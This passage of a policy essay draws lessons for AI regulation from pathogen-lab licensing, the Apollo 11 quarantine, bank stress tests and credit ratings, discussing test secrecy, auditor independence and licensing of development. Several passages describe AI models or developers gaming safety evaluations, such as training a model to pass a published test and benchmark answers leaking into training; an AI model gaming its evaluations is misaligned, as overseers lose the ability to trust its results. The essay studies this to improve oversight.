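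Canada therefore requires someone to assess how dangerous the new virus is, though the assessment may be wrong. The notice goes to people inside the institution, and the safety officer does not seem to have the power to stop the work. The Centre's employee told Hadshar that completely unknown pathogens would be hard to deal with, because it is difficult to justify putting them in the strictest category without evidence.

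US experts have considered replacing the list. In 2010 a National Research Council committee examined whether regulators could predict a pathogen's danger from its genome. It concluded that predictions certain enough for regulation were decades away, if not more than a century. It also warned that a method for predicting which sequences are deadly would help someone design them. As a partial substitute, it suggested a database of "sequences of concern" that would prompt a closer look. In 2015 a federal committee proposed that the CDC explore a risk-based approach, but the proposal had led to little by 2023. One of the interviewees for *Catching bugs* thought officials were afraid of that approach. If a laboratory had an accident, the CDC might be liable for having misjudged the risk, whereas under a checklist it can answer that the laboratory should have followed the list.

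Checklists also have real advantages. Nobody needs a fresh assessment to know that plague is dangerous or how to contain it, and a fixed list is easier for inspectors and laboratories to follow. Canada keeps its lists of known dangers and adds risk assessment for everything else.­

### The Apollo 11 quarantine

Both countries' rules were partly a response to earlier attacks, particularly the anthrax letters of 2001. Karnofsky's list also covers a precaution against a hazard nobody had observed. When the Apollo 11 astronauts returned from the moon in 1969, NASA quarantined them, their spacecraft and their rock samples for 21 days in case they had brought back harmful microbes, though few scientists thought life on the moon was likely. Congress at first left the quarantine laboratory out of NASA's budget, then approved about $8 million for it in 1966. NASA had to press for the money because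 the US Public Health Service and the Department of Agriculture would not approve the release of the samples without proper containment.

The quarantine was much less strict in practice than on paper. The capsule vented air into the atmosphere on its way down to keep the cabin from becoming dangerously hot. No ship's crane could safely lift it with the crew aboard, so the astronauts climbed out at sea. Gloves burst in the laboratory and exposed technicians to moon dust. The plan was to break quarantine if an astronaut fell seriously ill. The National Academies' *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) judged the quarantine program a failure. The historian Dagomar Degroot agreed, writing that it looked like a success "only because it was not needed", according to History News Network's *Science Historian*. Apollo shows that a government will pay for precautions against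 a speculative danger if an agency with the power to withhold approval insists on them. It also shows that people readily compromise those precautions when they conflict with the mission.

### Licensing AI development

Anderson-Samways and Acharya draw four main lessons for AI:

- Governments should consider requiring a licence to develop the riskiest models as well as to release them, since a dangerous model could be stolen before release. Less risky work should stay exempt.
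- Governments should employ expert inspectors of their own, with continuous training and outside advisers.
- Regulators should combine checklists with risk assessment.
- Where nobody can assess the risk reliably, it may be necessary to slow or pause development until someone can.

The case study says that some of its lessons do not come from the case. Some are proposals that AI experts already favoured, for which the program happens to be a model, and others are general points about regulation. The US record gives some support to the first two lessons, since it shows that a government can license research and find qualified people to inspect it, although the case study says AI experts will probably be harder to hire. The argument for a pause is an analogy with the 2010 committee's difficulties over genomes, and the program itself never tried a pause.

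They also worry that companies would train models to pass a published safety test, much as laboratories tidy up before an inspection. They propose keeping the tests secret and changing them often. Surprise visits might help less than they do in laboratories, because a model trained to pass a test will pass it whenever it is given.

Hadshar gives several reasons to be careful when comparing biology with AI. The risks in biology are much better understood. More of the research takes place in universities and government, and the riskiest work is more centralised, which gives the state more influence. As far as she could tell, a single federal laboratory held all of Canada's group 4 pathogens in 2019. She also suggests that biologists may be more committed to the public good. The Centre's employee, who used to regulate tobacco, found that laboratories wanted to comply, while tobacco companies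 were less interested in public health. The employee expected commercial motives to matter more in AI. This difference in motives worries me most, because Canada's system depends on laboratories reporting their own accidents.

No US law requires a licence to develop AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei describes the state laws that his company, Anthropic, supported, including those in California and New York, as transparency laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. By 30 November, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, US legislation had largely stalled, though the incoming Democratic Congress might revive it. The EU's code of practice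 leaves companies to write their own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas a licensing authority would set them.

Amodei has moved towards the first of the four lessons. In June he proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, and that the government be able to block the release of any model that failed. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling for outside testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI, and government power to block risky training. These measures would regulate development as well as release, as the pathogen rules do.

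He relies more on outsiders than *Catching bugs* recommends. In his June essay, he would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework published alongside the essay, developers would hire the evaluator themselves, which raises the familiar problem of auditors who depend on the companies they check.

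Amodei is more cautious about slowing down than Anderson-Samways and Acharya. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. But Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, though the American researcher waiting to work with a select agent expected to wait a year. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

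Amodei says companies that comply with new rules should still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this statement in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The largest remaining difference from the pathogen rules is the burden of proof. A laboratory must satisfy the government before it starts work, whereas under Amodei's June proposal a model could go ahead unless the government determined that its risks were unacceptable. A confidential Anthropic draft from October, described in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), set the threshold for blocking a model at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Someone would have to estimate those numbers before any harm occurred. For months after May 2025, Anthropic could not show whether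 the risk from its own models was low or high. A licensing authority could hold back such a model, but a government that first had to show the danger probably could not.

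## Statistical and market evidence: bank stress tests and credit ratings

Banking crises, like laboratory outbreaks, are too rare for useful statistics. But banks publish accounts and their shares trade every day, so economists can measure how bankers and investors respond to a stress test. Nathan Barnard drew on that research for his 2023 study of bank stress tests, which Karnofsky's list includes without naming Barnard. He told Aaron, host of the podcast Pigeon Hour, that the analogy with AI was "not terribly weak", but that he did not want to overstate it.

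### How a stress test works

Every year the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, tests whether the country's largest banks would stay solvent in a hypothetical crisis that it writes. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property loses 39% of its value, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

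The Fed then runs its own models on each bank's data to estimate losses over nine quarters. The Federal Reserve Board's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that the loss on most loans is the chance that the borrower defaults, times the share of the balance the bank would not recover, times the amount owed. The Fed offsets these losses with the income the bank would still earn. It also assumes that the bank keeps lending as much as before, so a bank can't pass by shrinking.

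Suppose a bank has $60 billion of mortgages and $50 billion of other loans. In the scenario, 10% of the mortgages default and the bank loses 40% of each, which costs $2.4 billion. Of the other loans, 12% default and the bank loses 60% of each, which costs $3.6 billion. Income of $2 billion reduces the total loss from $6 billion to $4 billion. The table shows the results if the bank starts with $10 billion of capital and if it starts with $8 billion. Its risk-weighted assets are $100 billion, so each $1 billion of capital is one percentage point of its capital ratio.

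| Invented bank | Starts with $10 billion | Starts with $8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ratio before the crisis | 10% | 8% |
| Lowest ratio in the crisis | 6% | 4% |
| Legal minimum | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Buffer: the 4-point fall, plus 0.5 points for a year's dividends | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Capital the bank must hold today | 9% | 9% |
| Result | May pay dividends and buy back shares | Fed limits payouts until the bank has more capital |

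(The example leaves out taxes and the extra requirements for the very largest banks.)

The buffer dates from 2020. Before that, the Fed could object to a bank's plans for dividends and share buybacks because the numbers were bad or because it thought the bank managed its risks badly. Barnard describes this older system as if it still applied. In a 2025 speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr, a Fed governor who worked at the Treasury during the 2009 test, says the Fed stopped objecting on risk-management grounds when it introduced the buffer.

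### What the research can show

The best evidence comes from the first test, in 2009, when investors did not know which banks were sound. Regulators tested 19 institutions and told ten to raise a combined $75 billion. Nine of the ten raised their share from private investors within six months, and the price of insuring against a big bank's default fell back to its level before the worst of the crisis.

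Barnard cites two statistical studies, by Morgan and colleagues and by Georgescu and colleagues, of share prices around the announcement of test results. Both found abnormal returns, meaning that the tested banks' shares moved more than ordinary market movements would explain, which suggests that investors learned something from the results. Barnard thinks it plausible that no other news on those days explains the movements, but neither study included a placebo test, which would check whether the same method also finds "effects" on days without an announcement. In any case, a price movement shows only that the results were news to investors, since a test that wrongly reassured them would move prices too.

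Other research looks at whether banks game the tests. Cornett and colleagues compared banks just above the size at which testing began with banks just below it. In the quarter before a test, the tested banks cut dividends and buybacks below the level of the others, and in other quarters they paid out more. It looks like they were temporarily holding back payouts to do better on the test, though Cornett and colleagues did not check whether the two groups differed in other ways. Barnard considers this gaming minor and concludes that banks have largely failed to game the system.

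Barr gives a more worrying example. In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They would have been little help in a real recession, because the banks would have had to keep renewing them as the price soared. The banks could do this without seeing the Fed's models because they knew the scenario would be a deep recession, as it is every year. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

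Barnard also asked whether the Fed was gentler with big banks. Schneider and colleagues found that it was tougher on them, since large banks were more likely to fail the stress tests than their results on the Fed's models would predict. The Fed may still have been too lenient, because a large bank's collapse does more damage and might justify an even tougher test. But banks that failed the test did face real penalties, such as Citigroup, which lost about 6% of its market value after failing in 2014.

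None of this shows that stress tests have prevented a crisis. Large banks' capital has risen from roughly 5% of risk-weighted assets to 12% or more since the financial crisis, which must make them safer, but the Basel rules also became stricter over that period. The closest thing to a trial came in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. (Barnard dates the failure to 2022, when interest rates began to rise.) The bank had bought government bonds while rates were low. The bonds lost value as rates rose, and its depositors, most of them uninsured, rushed to withdraw their money.

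Barnard counts this as weak evidence against stress tests, because a good one should have caught the bank's failure to protect itself against rising rates. The Fed's test probably would not have, because the Fed models its standard scenario on American recessions since the Second World War, and interest rates usually fall in a recession. A bank could pass that test and still be ruined by rising rates. Barr, who took charge of supervision in 2022, says the Fed has also run exploratory scenarios, including one with stagflation, but these do not affect how much capital a bank must hold.

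### Two failures before 2008

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages. They had their own regulator and their own stress test. They passed the test easily, but then needed $191 billion of public money to stay solvent.

The test had several faults. The regulator never updated its model, which relied on data available in 1993. In the test's worst scenario, house prices fell 13%, but they actually fell 18%. The test also ignored what a housing slump would do to the companies' future income. Barnard notes that a harsher scenario would also have failed sound companies, and that it was not obvious beforehand where to draw the line.

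He presents the episode mainly as a lesson about independence, because the two companies had great influence over their regulator. But the research he relies on traces the stale data to the regulator's legal duty to keep the companies fully informed of changes to the model, which made the model hard to change. That suggests a different lesson, about how much a tested company is entitled to know. Barr uses the episode similarly, as an example of a test that became formulaic and missed growing risks.

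The credit rating agencies failed differently. US rules obliged some investors to rely on their ratings, and before 2008 the agencies gave top ratings to bundles of risky mortgages. The banks that issued the bundles paid for the ratings, and the agencies helped design the products they then rated, so a good rating was close to guaranteed. Reforms after the crisis stopped agencies from rating products they had helped design.

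Companies also paid for ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those ratings held up much better, so payment by the issuer can't be the whole explanation. Barnard's account suggests that two other conditions mattered. Only a few large banks created the mortgage products, so an agency that displeased one of them could lose a lot of business. The models used to rate these products were also opaque, so outsiders could not easily tell that an agency was being too generous, and its reputation was at little risk. Both conditions apply to AI, which has only a handful of leading developers and few outsiders who can judge whether a safety evaluation was any good.

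### Should the company see the test?

Barnard's first lesson for AI is to keep the details of a test secret from the company that has to pass it. Anderson-Samways and Acharya reached the same view in their study of pathogen laboratories. Barnard describes secrecy as accepted practice in banking and writes that the Fed disclosed neither its models nor its scenarios. He is wrong about the scenarios, which the Fed announced by 15 February each year. It also published a description of its models and their main variables, though not the full equations.

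The Fed has since given up most of the remaining secrecy about its stress tests. In December 2024 it announced that it would open its models and scenarios to public comment, and that month banking trade associations sued it over that secrecy. In October 2025 it published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models. In February 2026 it froze the banks' buffers until 2027 so that new ones could reflect the public's comments (Federal Reserve Board, 2026). On 30 September 2026 it made the changes permanent by six votes to one, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). The Fed will now ask for comments every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models.

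The Fed will also average each bank's stress test results over two years, starting in 2028, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

The Fed gave several reasons for the new openness. Academics and analysts can find mistakes in a published model, banks can plan their capital if they know what a new line of business will cost them, and investors can judge the banks better. In a Federal Reserve Board (2025) press release, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed had made its commitment "in an effort to avoid litigation" and that capital requirements should not escape public scrutiny.

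Barr cast the only vote against. He had argued that publishing the models is like handing out exam questions in advance. Banks could buy assets whose risks the models underestimate, and if they all bought the same ones, the financial system would become more fragile. He also argued that every change to a model would take longer, and that banks would complain about the parts that are too harsh but not the parts that are too lenient, so their comments would push the models towards leniency. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a university research group, argues that more disclosure is generally better, but that there can be too much because banks behave strategically.

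It is too early to say who is right. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell 2026) reported that large banks' capital fell less in the 2026 test than in any since 2020. This was the first test after the Fed published its models. But the scenario and some of the models had also changed, so the result doesn't show that anyone gamed the test.

The Fed did keep one useful protection. Under its 2025 proposal, which the final rules largely follow, it measures banks' balance sheets as of 30 September and publishes the draft scenario only afterwards, so banks can't change the balance sheets being tested in response to the scenario. An AI evaluator could similarly require a company to hand over a finished model before the evaluator chooses the test questions. The questions would work only once, though, because the company could train its next model on them. And like the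 banks with their recession contracts, the company could still prepare for the general type of question.

Publishing a test is riskier in AI than in banking, because a model can learn the answers without anyone intending to cheat. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. Epoch AI (September 2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI said in February that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Publishing the benchmark helped to spoil it, but also let OpenAI check the tests for errors.

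The sensible compromise is probably to publish the method, the pass mark and retired questions, and to let outside experts check the live questions in confidence. It is unclear whether a regulator could defend that in court. The banks had a strong complaint because the test result determined how much capital they had to hold. Barr would therefore use fixed rules to set the capital requirement and have supervisors use the test to look for weaknesses, with no legal need to publish it.

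An if-then commitment does the opposite, since failing the test stops the release. If a government enforced one, the company would have billions of dollars at stake and a strong reason to demand to see the test. A law that licenses AI models would need to specify what the examiner may keep secret.

### Who chooses and pays the examiner?

The credit ratings are Barnard's main evidence for his second lesson, that a company should not choose and pay its own examiner. This is his best-supported lesson, and governments and AI companies are not following it. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. A company normally chooses and pays its auditor, so unless the government sets other terms, the arrangement will look more like a credit rating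 than a stress test. The companies will also pick their auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due.

An outside auditor is still better than none, and its reputation would suffer if it found nothing wrong at a company that later caused a disaster. But the rating agencies also had reputations to protect, and their ratings were still unreliable.

Car insurers fund the American crash-test institute that Kevin Frazier studied for Karnofsky's list. They pay claims when cars are dangerous, so they want accurate tests, and a carmaker can't switch to a more lenient tester. AI has no equivalent yet, because few insurers carry much of the risk of an AI catastrophe. A simpler reform would be to fund audits through a levy on all the large developers and have a public body assign the auditors. The companies would still pay, but an auditor would gain nothing by pleasing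 them. Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays, since the rating agencies gave in to the threat that a bank would go elsewhere.

### Independence needs a backstop

Barnard's third lesson is that the examiner should be independent of politicians as well as industry. He says the Fed's independence let it act quickly in 2009 without waiting for new legislation. He also points to Europe, where an EU agency's tests missed weaknesses in banks that failed soon afterwards, and testing improved once the European Central Bank took over in 2014. He admits that the difference may have had more to do with competence than independence.

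Judge gives a different account of the 2009 stress test in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. Her study is part of a later series that Microsoft commissioned, in which experts from other fields describe how those fields test for safety. She argues that regulators could risk a rigorous test because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion to rescue any bank that failed it. Without that money, in her view, they would have hesitated to publish bad news that might start a panic. Barr also says the government's backstop played a big role.

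Judge's account is more convincing than Barnard's because it explains why a regulator would want to find problems. It also corrects Barnard's, since the $700 billion came from legislation. The Fed's independence let it run the test, but it was safe to report the results honestly because that money was available.

The same difficulty could easily arise in AI. If an examiner found that a model used by hundreds of millions of people was dangerous, withdrawing it would disrupt businesses everywhere, and the examiner would face great pressure to find the risk tolerable. Testing before release avoids much of this pressure. For models already in use, the equivalent of the $700 billion might be a prepared way to roll back to an older version. The paper by O'Brien, Williams and Ee on Karnofsky's list covers this subject.

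Independence has also protected the Fed less than Barnard hoped. The Fed changed its test under the threat of a lawsuit, and an independent agency can be sued as easily as any other. Barnard believes the Fed and the armed forces are unusual among US institutions in having professionals rather than political appointees at senior levels, and he suggests that this strengthens the case for giving the military a larger role in regulating AI. This extension of his argument is harder to accept, because the military also buys AI and so would have its own conflict of interest as an examiner.

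### Waiting for a crisis

Barnard's last main lesson is that strong rules usually come only after a disaster. Congress separated commercial from investment banking in 1933, during the Depression, and the Fed began its stress tests during the 2008–09 crisis. In the podcast, Barnard said that financial rules made after crises have a good record, while those made at other times have a poor one. He accepted that this is little comfort if the first AI disaster is too severe to recover from.

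The pattern fits finance reasonably well, but the sample is small. Barnard acknowledges that the first Basel accord, in 1988, is a partial exception, though it was too weak to prevent the crash. The AI laws passed in 2025 are another partial exception, and they are also weak because companies still set their own thresholds. So far, the AI record is consistent with his view that weak rules can come early but strong ones need a shock.

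In 2009, however, the Fed could adopt stress testing, which banks already used. If a crisis creates the political will for strong AI rules, regulators will probably use whatever tests already exist, which is a good reason to develop them now.

Strict rules also spread between countries more easily than one might fear. Banks move some business to countries with looser rules, but after 2009 the major central banks all introduced stress tests without any formal agreement. Barnard thinks they mostly copied the US because its 2009 test had worked. This is mildly encouraging for a country that worries about losing AI companies by regulating first, although central bankers share a professional culture that AI regulators don't yet have.

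The effect of a crisis also wears off. In 2020 the Fed gave up its power to block payouts over poor risk management, and in 2025 it published its models in full. 鲍 reports that all the large banks passed this year's test and then returned a record amount to their shareholders.
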